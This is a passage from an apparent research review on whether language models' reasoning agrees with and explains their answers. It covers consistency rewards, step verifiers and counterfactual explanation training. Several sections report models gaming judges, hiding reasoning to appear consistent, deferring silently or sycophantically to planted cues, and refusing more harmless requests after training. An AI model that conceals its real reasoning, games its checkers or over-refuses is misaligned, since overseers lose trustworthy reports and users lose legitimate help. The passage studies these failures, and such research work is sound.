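**Shuffling the options.** ACRE turns the shuffling test into a reward. The model answers a second time, using its original reasoning but with the options in a new order. The response earns an extra 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if exactly one is, 0.3 if both are the same wrong answer, and nothing otherwise. If a right first answer earns 1 as usual, the total is 2 when the second answer is also right and 1.9 when it is wrong. This penalty is small, although GRPO magnifies it when the responses in a group are otherwise equal. Rewards change more for wrong first answers,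 which now earn 0.9 if the reasoning leads to the right option on the second try. ACRE therefore mainly protects sound reasoning that training would otherwise discourage because the final answer was wrong.

Compared with GRPO alone, ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video and 1.5 on maths. In a smaller run, it used 24% more computing time. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, the benchmark the researchers used to compare values for the extra reward. Every other value they tried also beat GRPO on MMVU by at least two points, so the choice of value explains only part of the gain.

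In self-consistency sampling, Wang and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short, add noise to the image and let the model finish several times. The fewer different answers it gives, the higher the reward. Average accuracy on six image benchmarks rose by 7.7 points with the reinforcement-learning algorithm RLOO, but by only 0.9 with GRPO. But a model that settles on an answer before it starts to reason will give the same answer every time, so the reward can favour reasoning that doesn't affect the answer.

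CLARity uses a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a checker. The checker reads the question and the reasoning, but not the answer, and lists the options that the reasoning supports. The response loses a point if the checker finds none or if its list differs from the model's answer. Before this stage, the model trains on 500 questions with a reward for discussing the options one at a time, which makes its reasoning easier to check. CLARity also recombines options from easy questions to make harder ones.

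CLARity raised consistency from 75.3% to 91.8%, averaged over law and medicine. The headline accuracy gain of 7.5 points counts only responses that are both right and consistent. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 61.1% to 61.3%. On the legal questions, the number of wrong answers with matching reasoning rose from 513 to 840 out of about 2,100. A consistent response was wrong 35% of the time after outcome-only training and 42% of the time after CLARity. A reader could previously treat a mismatch between answer and reasoning as a warning, but CLARity removed many of those warnings without correcting the answers.

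The checker's ability also affects the reasoning the model learns to write. A 1.5-billion-parameter checker caught only 40% of the mismatches that a much larger model found, and training with it produced simpler, more superficial reasoning. Even with the seven-billion-parameter checker, skipping the first stage led to much shorter reasoning that no longer went through the options. The model may have learned to hide complex reasoning to avoid penalties, as Lin and colleagues suggest, so rewarding visible reasoning may teach a model only to appear consistent.

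**Ranking whole responses.** Jia and colleagues have gpt-oss-20b compare all the correct responses to a question and rank them by the quality of their reasoning. If there are four and the middle two tie, their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while a wrong response gets 0. The judge checks for gaps, calculation errors and contradictions, so this reward covers more than agreement.

Having a judge rank the responses raised the share that were both correct and consistent from 47.4% to 54.7%. Having the same judge score each response separately raised it to 52.3%. When the researchers repeated the judging, the ranking rewards varied less than the separate scores. Using a model to score each step of the reasoning kept inconsistency from growing much, but accuracy was only 49.1%, about the same as before training.

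CORA treats consistency between a model's reasoning and its answer as a natural language inference problem, the task in e-SNLI. The premise is the question with the model's reasoning, and the hypothesis is "The final answer is" followed by the answer. A small classifier, trained on labels from GPT-5, estimates the probability that the two are consistent, and this probability is the reward.

Cao and colleagues calculate separate advantages for consistency and for the answer, then take their weighted sum. Late in training, the responses in a group are often all correct or all incorrect, so any difference in consistency would dominate a combined reward. When they combined the rewards instead, inconsistency fell to about 1% or less on three of five benchmarks, but accuracy was one to three points lower than with separate advantages.

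Some of CORA's accuracy gains probably have causes other than better agreement between explanation and answer. The two-billion-parameter model improved from 51% to 63% on the visual puzzles while 99.9% of its responses remained inconsistent, so better agreement can't explain that gain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 13% to 17% on MathVision, a set of maths problems with images, but a model less than half its size scored 19% with ordinary GRPO. One table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency on MathVision as 16% and another implies 61%, perhaps because the second includes responses without a usable answer. If so, part of its accuracy gain may come from finishing more of its responses.

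Entailment can also connect an answer to evidence outside the model. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained text-only models to answer questions from documents and cite them. For each correct statement, the reward rises by 0.5 if the cited documents support it and falls by 0.5 if they don't. Citation scores improved, but this reward doesn't score the reasoning before the answer.

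### What the judges miss

The consistency rates depend on how accurate the judges are. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the same responses, and all three agreed on 89% to 94% of them. But models can make the same mistakes. The judge in *Prioritizing the Best* wasn't given the images, so it sometimes reported a false mismatch when only the image showed what options A to D meant. It also misread responses that changed their answer late. These errors probably affected the results both before and after training, so they are unlikely to explain a rise from 6% to 19%.

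Errors in the judge matter more when the judge also supplies the reward. CORA's classifier missed 24% of mismatches on maths but only about 2% on the puzzles, which may be why inconsistency fell much further on the puzzles. GPT-5 provided the labels for the classifier and also judged the final results. If it consistently misjudges some kinds of response, training could exploit those errors and the evaluation would score the result as an improvement.

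Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect judge would measure only agreement. Shuffling the options could also expose a model that tends to choose option B because of its position and then generates reasoning to support it. But in ACRE, the model receives the video again when it answers a second time, so it can reach the same answer without using its reasoning.

Agreement between reasoning and answer can also be the wrong goal when the reasoning is bad. Zhao and colleagues started the models' reasoning with a false statement and found that the models whose accuracy held up best were also the most inconsistent. These models often ignored the false statement and answered correctly from the image. In the researchers' own training runs, a consistency reward restored agreement between the reasoning and the answers, but combining it with training on misleading captions made training unstable,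 and the model risked falling back on shortcuts.

### Do text-only models drift too?

The legal and medical experiments show that text-only models can drift substantially, but how much they drift depends on the task. When Jia and colleagues trained their vision-language model on GSM8K, a set of text-only school maths problems, its inconsistency on the image benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. A comparison run on image questions ended at 8.2%. During training, the judge flagged at most 0.4% of the maths responses, compared with 6% to 11% of the responses to image questions.

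The absence of images may not be the reason. GSM8K's answers are numbers, and a model that works through the steps correctly has little left to do to reach the answer. The multiple-choice format isn't the whole explanation either, because in the main experiment the inconsistency rate on open-ended image questions rose from 1.8% to 14.7%. In text-only questions about what a program outputs, two errors can cancel out and leave the right value. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an answer-only reward still gives full credit in that case.

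In the broadest text-only study, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic problems. They cut the reasoning short at every point to measure how much the model's answer depended on it, rather than whether the two contradicted each other. They also tested whether another model could reach the same answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Outcome-only training made the answer depend less on the reasoning on 19 tasks, and on 17 it made the reasoning less sufficient for the other model to reach the same answer.

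This probably happened because the model didn't need to reason in words on many of these tasks. Where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer immediately gave similar or slightly better accuracy. When the model can answer without reasoning in words, rewarding only right answers does nothing to keep its reasoning useful.

On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model before reinforcement learning to imitate reasoning written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without the final answers. With 64 examples, the dependence score after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the imitation step, and accuracy was also higher. The same outcome-only reward therefore strengthened the link between reasoning and answer once the model had a useful way to reason. Adding a reward for either dependence or sufficiency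 generally improved both, with about the same accuracy as outcome-only training.

These training experiments all used fairly small models, with at most about nine billion parameters. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model paired right answers with inconsistent reasoning less often than a three-billion-parameter one, but the rate rose during training for both. Zhao and colleagues found that four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were considerably more consistent than the open vision-language models. The commercial models' developers haven't published enough about the training to show whether size, a consistency reward or something else explains the difference.

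## What can a verifier establish about an explanation?

A verifier is a separate model or program that checks an explanation. Most of the judges in the reinforcement-learning experiments checked whether the reasoning supported the answer. A verifier can also check whether the reasoning is correct. Suppose someone buys four pens at 3 euros each, pays with a 20-euro note and wants to know the change.

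| Explanation | Answer | Are the steps correct? | Do they support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 × 3 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 | Yes | No |
| 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 6 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 8 | 8 | No | Yes |

In the last row, two errors cancel out, so checking only the answer would miss them. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers, gives an example where a model calculates a circle's area with the circumference formula, 2πr. For a radius of 2, that mistake gives the right number, 4π. *PRISM* (2026) uses a verifier that marks every step and then the final answer, and passes a solution only if all the marks are positive.

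Even the first row doesn't show that the explanation produced the answer, because the model may have remembered 8 from a similar problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. When models had to answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among their top candidates in 83% of these cases, compared with 63% for right answers with other kinds of faulty reasoning.

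### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Training can use either kind of check. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For feedback on answers, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that ended in the right number. For feedback on steps, they trained it on solutions that people had written, much as an explanation head trains on human rationales. Raters then took 200 solutions with right answers from each trained model and looked for wrong steps.

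The two models gave wrong answers at similar rates, 23.5% with feedback on answers and 22.3% with feedback on steps. But 19.8% of the first model's right answers came with at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. These last two rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. They are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

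The researchers also trained reward models, which score solutions so that a system can pick the best of many. One learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Another learned only from whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched the step labels more often (85%) than the answer labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Picking solutions with either reward model cut the share of right answers with faulty steps from 11.4% to about 4%. The lowest rate, 3.4%, came from a model trained first on human solutions and then on solutions chosen by a reward model that had learned from answers alone. They warn that these results may not hold outside maths, where wrong steps are more likely to lead to a good result.

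*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback. People labeled steps as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. A reward model based on GPT-4 learned to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps, each with a probability of 0.95, therefore scores about 0.6.

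For each of 500 test problems, the reward model trained on step feedback chose among 1,860 solutions. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step feedback also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. These results show that checking steps helps find right answers. They don't show how often the chosen reasoning was sound, because the researchers graded the chosen solutions by their final answers.

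### Correct steps and promising steps

Human labels are expensive, so many later verifiers are trained on automatic ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model continues a solution many times from one step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The score measures how promising the step is rather than whether it is correct. If a model writes 4 × 3 = 14 but corrects the error and reaches the right answer in seven of ten continuations, the wrong step scores 0.7. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the name "process reward model" for both kinds of score.

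Wrong steps often precede right answers. In *GRACE* (2026), models reasoned about texts they were given, and 49.5% of the responses that contained an unsupported step still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model corrected itself, and sometimes it relied on outside knowledge that happened to fit.

The estimated share of right answers with faulty reasoning varies widely with the task and the grading. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts it at 50% to 69% for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using a score cut-off that the researchers chose. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis of olympiad problems in which only 12.5% of right answers from o1, an early reasoning model, had fully correct reasoning.

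### How well do step verifiers work?

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The grading took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

The researchers then tested 29 models as verifiers. The best, GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, which is the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. A verifier that passes every step scores 50%, and the weakest language models passed nearly every step. A specialised step verifier with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 for finding the first error on an older benchmark, but 37.3 on this one.

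Longer reasoning made verifiers better. The score of gpt-oss-120b rose from 61 to 75 when it reasoned at length. Taking a majority vote over many quick checks hardly helped the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to see. All three solution writers were generally better at judging the steps in their solutions than at writing correct ones.

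In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then check each module separately. One competition solution showed early on that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, but a later step wrongly concluded from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The check of that module caught the error.

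The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results that mathematicians had refereed. It found 66% of the errors the referees had identified when it rewrote the proofs, and 54% when it checked them without rewriting. About 77% of the errors it reported matched one that a referee had found. On 100 research papers with known errors, a smaller model missed about 40% of the errors even after eight runs. For the refereed proofs, the researchers also checked whether each proof addressed the assigned problem, because a flawless proof of a different theorem would otherwise pass.

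### When the explanation is the answer

Formal proofs are much easier to verify. In a language such as Lean, every step has one meaning, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. If the task is to prove a theorem, the proof is also the answer, so the two can't contradict each other. A reader can also trust the theorem without knowing how the model found the proof.

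The program can't check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) addresses this by having models write the formal description of a task in two different languages and comparing the results. Using two languages made it somewhat less likely that two wrong descriptions would agree. When both descriptions were wrong, they had the same meaning in 21.9% of cases on one benchmark and 5.7% on another, compared with 25.2% and 10.1% when both were written in the same language.

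An explanation in ordinary language can also differ from the formal proof it accompanies. To train a verifier for written proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) labels a proof as correct only if its Lean version passes and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match it. For a proof with an error, the reward for judging steps is the share of correct steps the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it flags. A verifier that accepts every correct step and flags one of two incorrect ones gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. One that accepts every step gets zero, which discourages the leniency that Pandit and colleagues found.

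### What is a disagreement worth?

Most answers don't come with a formal proof, but a system can still check whether its answer and explanation agree. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the answer head is right on 90% of items, and the explanation supports the right answer on 85%. The value of the check depends on how often both are wrong on the same item.

| | Independent errors | Explanation fails wherever the answer fails | Errors never coincide |
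|---|---|---|---|
| Items where the outputs agree | 78% | 95% | 75% |
| Answers right when they agree | 98.1% | 89.5% | 100% |
| Answers right when they disagree | 61.4% | 100% | 60% |

In the middle column, the check is slightly harmful because it flags only right answers, which leaves accuracy on the unflagged answers below the 90% the user would have had without it.

Let $p$ be the accuracy of the answers, $q$ the accuracy of the explanations and $c$ the share of items on which both are wrong. The accuracy of the answers when the outputs agree is then

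$$A = \frac{p+q-1+c}{p+q-1+2c}$$

With $p = 0.90$ and $q = 0.85$, $A$ stays above 90% as long as $c$ is below about 0.094, so the check helps unless explanations support about 94% or more of the wrong answers. If explanations support half of the wrong answers, accuracy is 94% when the outputs agree. With more than two possible answers, agreement is stronger evidence, because both outputs can be wrong and still disagree.

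Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Two heads that share an encoder and training items probably have even more errors in common.

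*TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative a similar check is in reasoning models. It adds a short cue to a model's finished reasoning on a maths problem and has the model answer again. The second answer matched the first for 87.6% of right answers and 24.7% of wrong ones. If a model with these rates were right on 90% of questions, it would be right on 97% of those where its answers matched and 60% of the others, which is similar to the result for independent errors.

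That estimate is probably too favourable because the rates combine easy and hard benchmarks. The researchers scored how well agreement alone ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combined rates imply a score of 0.81, but the average over individual models and benchmarks was 0.75.

The check adds about 2% to the response time. The full method, which also uses the model's confidence, scored 0.89. Generating eight complete solutions and counting votes scored 0.88 and took 2.4 times as long as generating one. Voting also can't flag a mistake that all eight solutions share, and 243 of 7,485 unanimous answers were wrong. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) adds that solutions with the same answer can rest on very different reasoning, some of it made up.

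The judge that compares the outputs also makes mistakes. CORA's classifier missed 24% of mismatches on maths. In the example with independent errors, that miss rate would lower accuracy on the items that pass from 98.1% to 95.7%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can make verification worse if they tend to miss the same kinds of error. For example, if each judge misses a certain kind of error 60% of the time, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent. The paper also recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model it checks changes, because stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass the same checks.

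### How coupling weakens the warning

Tying an explanation more closely to its answer can make disagreement between them less useful for detecting wrong answers, because the two are no longer independent. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) had InstructGPT, an early instruction-trained model, answer 250 e-SNLI items and then explain its answers. The explanation supported the answer 98.8% of the time, but only 62% of the answers were right. Rejecting the three answers whose explanations didn't support them would have raised accuracy on the rest to 63% at most.

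When explanations nearly always support the answer, a verifier can learn more by comparing them with the input. Ye and Durrett did this with invented puzzles, such as working out from a list of facts who hangs out with a student. When InstructGPT answered before explaining, checking the explanation against the facts correctly indicated whether the answer was right on 89.6% of puzzles. Checking whether the explanation supported the answer did so on 57.2%. When the model explained first, the figures were 66.5% and 68.8%, so the better check depends on which comes first, the answer or the explanation.

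A designer therefore has to weigh any accuracy gained from coupling against the warnings lost. Suppose a consistency penalty makes every explanation in the 90/85 example follow the answer but leaves accuracy at 90%. When the errors were independent, the user could pick out 78% of the answers, of which 98% were correct. With the penalty, the user can't tell which answers are more reliable. If the penalty instead raised accuracy to 98% on all items, the gain would justify losing the warnings.

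### What to do with a flagged answer

A system can withhold a flagged answer, try again or refer the item to a person. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also suggests passing the item to a stronger model or collecting more data.

Withholding answers improves accuracy on the rest but also discards some right answers. If the errors were independent, the system would withhold 135 right answers and 85 wrong ones out of every 1,000 answers. Uesato and colleagues withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest reward-model scores. For the model trained on human solutions, this cut the error rate on the rest about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The reduction was only about threefold for the model trained on final answers. The researchers suggest that the reward model may assess answers more reliably when the steps are usually sound.

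*Post-Abstention* (2023) studies retrying as a separate task. Retrying requires a way to choose a better answer. Switching to the answer that the explanation supports would usually be a mistake here, because the explanation is right on only 39% of the disagreements. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers to their puzzles and took the first whose explanation matched the facts. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%, but this worked because a simple program could check the facts exactly. With a weaker check, retrying may only find a wrong answer that passes.

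Referring items to a person costs the most per item. Suppose a reviewer decides 95% of flagged items correctly. If the answer and the explanation fail independently, the reviewer would read 22% of all items and raise overall accuracy from 90% to 97.4%. If the explanation failed wherever the answer failed, the reviewer would read only 5% of items. Every answer among them would already be right, so the reviewer's mistakes would lower accuracy to 89.75%.

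## Can explanations be trained on the model's own behaviour instead?

A trainer can change the input, run the model again, and reward the original explanation if it helps an observer predict the new answer, whether or not it resembles a human rationale. A verifier that only reads the explanation can check its steps and whether they support the answer, but it can't determine what the model would have done with a different input.

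Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, illustrate it with the question of whether bacon is hard to get in Casablanca. The model answers yes, explaining that bacon is pork, which people seldom eat in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but the model answers that it is not hard to get. In tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, how well an explanation predicted such answers was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how factual and persuasive it was. Training a model to write convincing explanations may therefore not make them more predictive.

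LAS asks the observer to predict the answer that the explanation came with. In the new test, the observer already knows that answer and has to predict another one, so an explanation gains little by repeating it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, $G$ is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. $G$ is negative if explanations lower the observer's accuracy.

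### One round of training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this test into a training signal. The explanation is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A round on the stick item could go as follows, with the labels reduced to "entailed" and "not entailed", as in their experiments on SNLI:

1. The trainer adds a cue to the item, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is entailed". The altered input is the same item without the cue.
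2. The model reasons about both versions and answers them. Suppose it answers "entailed" with the cue and "not entailed" without it.
3. An observer, which is another language model, reads the version with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue.
4. The trainer compares this prediction with the model's real answer. If the reasoning only argues that a person with a stick can still count as empty-handed, the observer will probably predict "entailed", and the reasoning fails. If the reasoning admits that the professor's opinion settled the matter, the observer can predict "not entailed", and the reasoning passes.
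5. If the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes.
6. Training makes the passing version more likely and the failing version less likely.

Let $r^+$ be reasoning that passes and $r^-$ reasoning that fails, with answers $y^+$ and $y^-$. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the loss is

$$L = -R\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

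The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the observer, compared with an observer that saw only the answer. The human rationale would be a bad target in this round because it argues for "not entailed", which is not what the model answered, and doesn't mention the professor.

The method doesn't discourage the model from deferring to professors, as long as the reasoning shows when it does. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut her husband had saved for himself, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would change its normal answer of yes to fit the user's view.

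### Large gains on planted cues, small ones elsewhere

With planted cues, the observer has to recognise both when a cue changed the answer and when it didn't. Hase and Potts score this as the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers and the share of uninfluenced answers that the observer identifies correctly, so an observer that never suspects the cue scores zero.

For gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets of entailment, ethics and law questions. On SNLI, the observer detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. An observer that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The improvement also carried over to kinds of cue left out of training. On general-knowledge questions, training beat the best prompt by 25 points for Qwen3-235B, even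 though one of the prompts described the test to the model.

Much of the improvement came from rewriting. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with the same score but no rewriting. This took more than ten hours to reach a level that rewriting reached in two, and it scored about 67% on new cues, compared with 81% for rewriting. It also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

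The training helped little with cues that argue against an option, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. If the model had learned to report whatever influenced it, it should have improved substantially on both. It may have learned something narrower, such as checking for suggested answers and saying whether it followed them.

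The gains were also much smaller when a language model wrote the altered inputs, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most, with observers predicting about two points more of the answers. On two of the four datasets, an observer that saw only the answers improved as well, so the model had become more predictable by changing its answers rather than by explaining them better. Hase and Potts mix the model's own answers to altered inputs into the training data to keep its behaviour stable, but the loss covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so both can change.

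### Choosing what may change

*Self-CTRL* can train a model's explanations, its behaviour, or both at once. The model describes how it handles a class of inputs and responds to one input from that class, without seeing either output while it writes the other. The reward is high when the description predicts the response.

One experiment used an exact reward to train a model to describe its own behaviour. The model learned to imitate 100 named coins with different biases by writing sequences of heads and tails. For 50 coins, it also learned to state the probability of heads. For 40 others, its only further training was a reward for stating probabilities that fitted its own sequences. The last ten coins were for testing. The reward is the log-likelihood of the sequence under the stated probability. If the model writes seven heads and three tails, stating 0.7 gives a reward of −6.1, 0.5 gives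 −6.9 and 0.2 gives −11.9. The model does best by stating the frequency it produces, even if the original coin had a different bias.

On the ten test coins, the fit between stated and actual frequencies ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of all 90 other coins reached 0.62. Checking a model's descriptions against its own behaviour therefore improved its descriptions of new coins about as much as giving it the right answers.

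The other experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rules about which requests it refuses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the observer, predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests with and without the rule. It also wrote new requests that the model should refuse according to the rule.

| What training could change | Gain in prediction ($G$) | Model refused when its rule said it should | Harmful requests that succeeded |
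|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | −9% | 36% | 15% |
| The rules | 81% | 92% | smaller drop |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |
| The responses | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |

Training the model's responses made it safer, but made its rules less useful for predicting its behaviour. It also refused 10% of harmless requests instead of 1%, an increase that a user would notice, though the researchers call it small. A comparison model, trained by rewarding good responses without showing the judge any rule, did slightly better on the test in the third column. The stated rule may therefore have contributed little to the change in behaviour.

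Here too, a model can earn a reward for consistency in trivial ways. Models often drifted towards saying that they follow the principle "be safe", which is hard to contradict and predicts almost nothing. To prevent this, the researchers asked for specific conditions in each rule and used a jury of judges with opposing ethical theories, who should disagree about what a vague rule permits. They also penalised needless refusals, because a model that says it refuses everything and does so is perfectly consistent. They acknowledge that the method may favour behaviour that is easy to describe over behaviour that works better but is harder to describe.

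### Targets from measurements of the model

Li and colleagues avoid changes in behaviour by keeping the model under study frozen and training a separate copy, or a different model, to explain it. They take the training targets from three kinds of measurement. The first identifies the kinds of text that activate a feature inside the model, for example "city names". In the second, the model completes "Paris is the capital of" while part of its internal activity is replaced with activity from the same sentence about Rome, and they record whether the answer changes and to what. In the third, they remove a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question and again record whether the answer changes and to what.

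The table shows how often the explainer predicted the whole outcome correctly when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Internal activity replaced | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training on its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen items so that about half of the answers changed. Training targets based on this behaviour differ from human rationales most importantly in that a person who knew only the right answer could not have supplied them.

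A model's advantage in explaining itself may come from being similar to the model explained, rather than from being the same model. The older Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 77.0 out of 100 against 76.2. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The training targets are also imperfect, because the recorded descriptions of features contain errors. Li and colleagues warn that people could rely too much on self-descriptions that sound accurate, and want more rigorous methods to check them wherever the stakes are high.

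### What if the model changes while it learns to explain itself?

A training set built from a model's behaviour can go out of date, because learning to explain can change how the model answers. The model would then learn to describe an earlier version of itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on three tasks. The model had to say whether its answer would change without a hint, whether its moral judgement would change if a story had a different narrator, and whether it would refuse a request from a user in a different role. All the targets came from the model before training. A second loss term kept the model's answers close to the original ones.

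Some answers still changed during training, so on some items the correct explanation differed between the original and trained models. On those items, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks, although it had been trained only on explanations of the original model's behaviour. Without the second loss term, the answers changed more and the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better.

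To test whether the answer and explanation share evidence, the researchers also copied internal activity from one hinted question into another, one position at a time, and measured the effect on both outputs. The effects on the answer and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second loss term. This is better evidence of a link than the noise tests on T5-Base, because each change was local and the model didn't need retraining. But the experiment shows this link in a model trained on one narrow task, where computing the answer is most of what the explanation requires.

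It is less clear how accurate the targets have to be. When the researchers replaced some targets with random wrong ones, the effect disappeared once fewer than about 70% matched the model's current behaviour. But the effect persisted when all the targets came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose correct explanations matched Qwen's on only 53% of items, although the share of explanations that fit the model's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. Random errors may do more harm than the errors of a similar model.

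### Explanations that help without any training

Special training would matter less if ordinary explanations already predicted behaviour well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Most inputs were short profiles, such as one of a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. The profiles in each pair came from real data and differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer for the second profile, with and without seeing its explanation for the first.

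Every model's explanations helped on average, with a gain $G$ of 11% to 37%. Part of the remaining gap to 100% is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, and a perfect observer could have reached 78%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An observer that relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly, and a user who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

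### Trained explanations that mislead strong observers

The results are less encouraging for behaviour that is harder to predict. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, searched a model's responses to real users' prompts for anything unexpected, then edited the prompt in several ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a short random-number function as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

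Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in two ways. In the first, the model answered yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. This training worked on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on questions with planted hints, although it hadn't focused on hints. On new investigations, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

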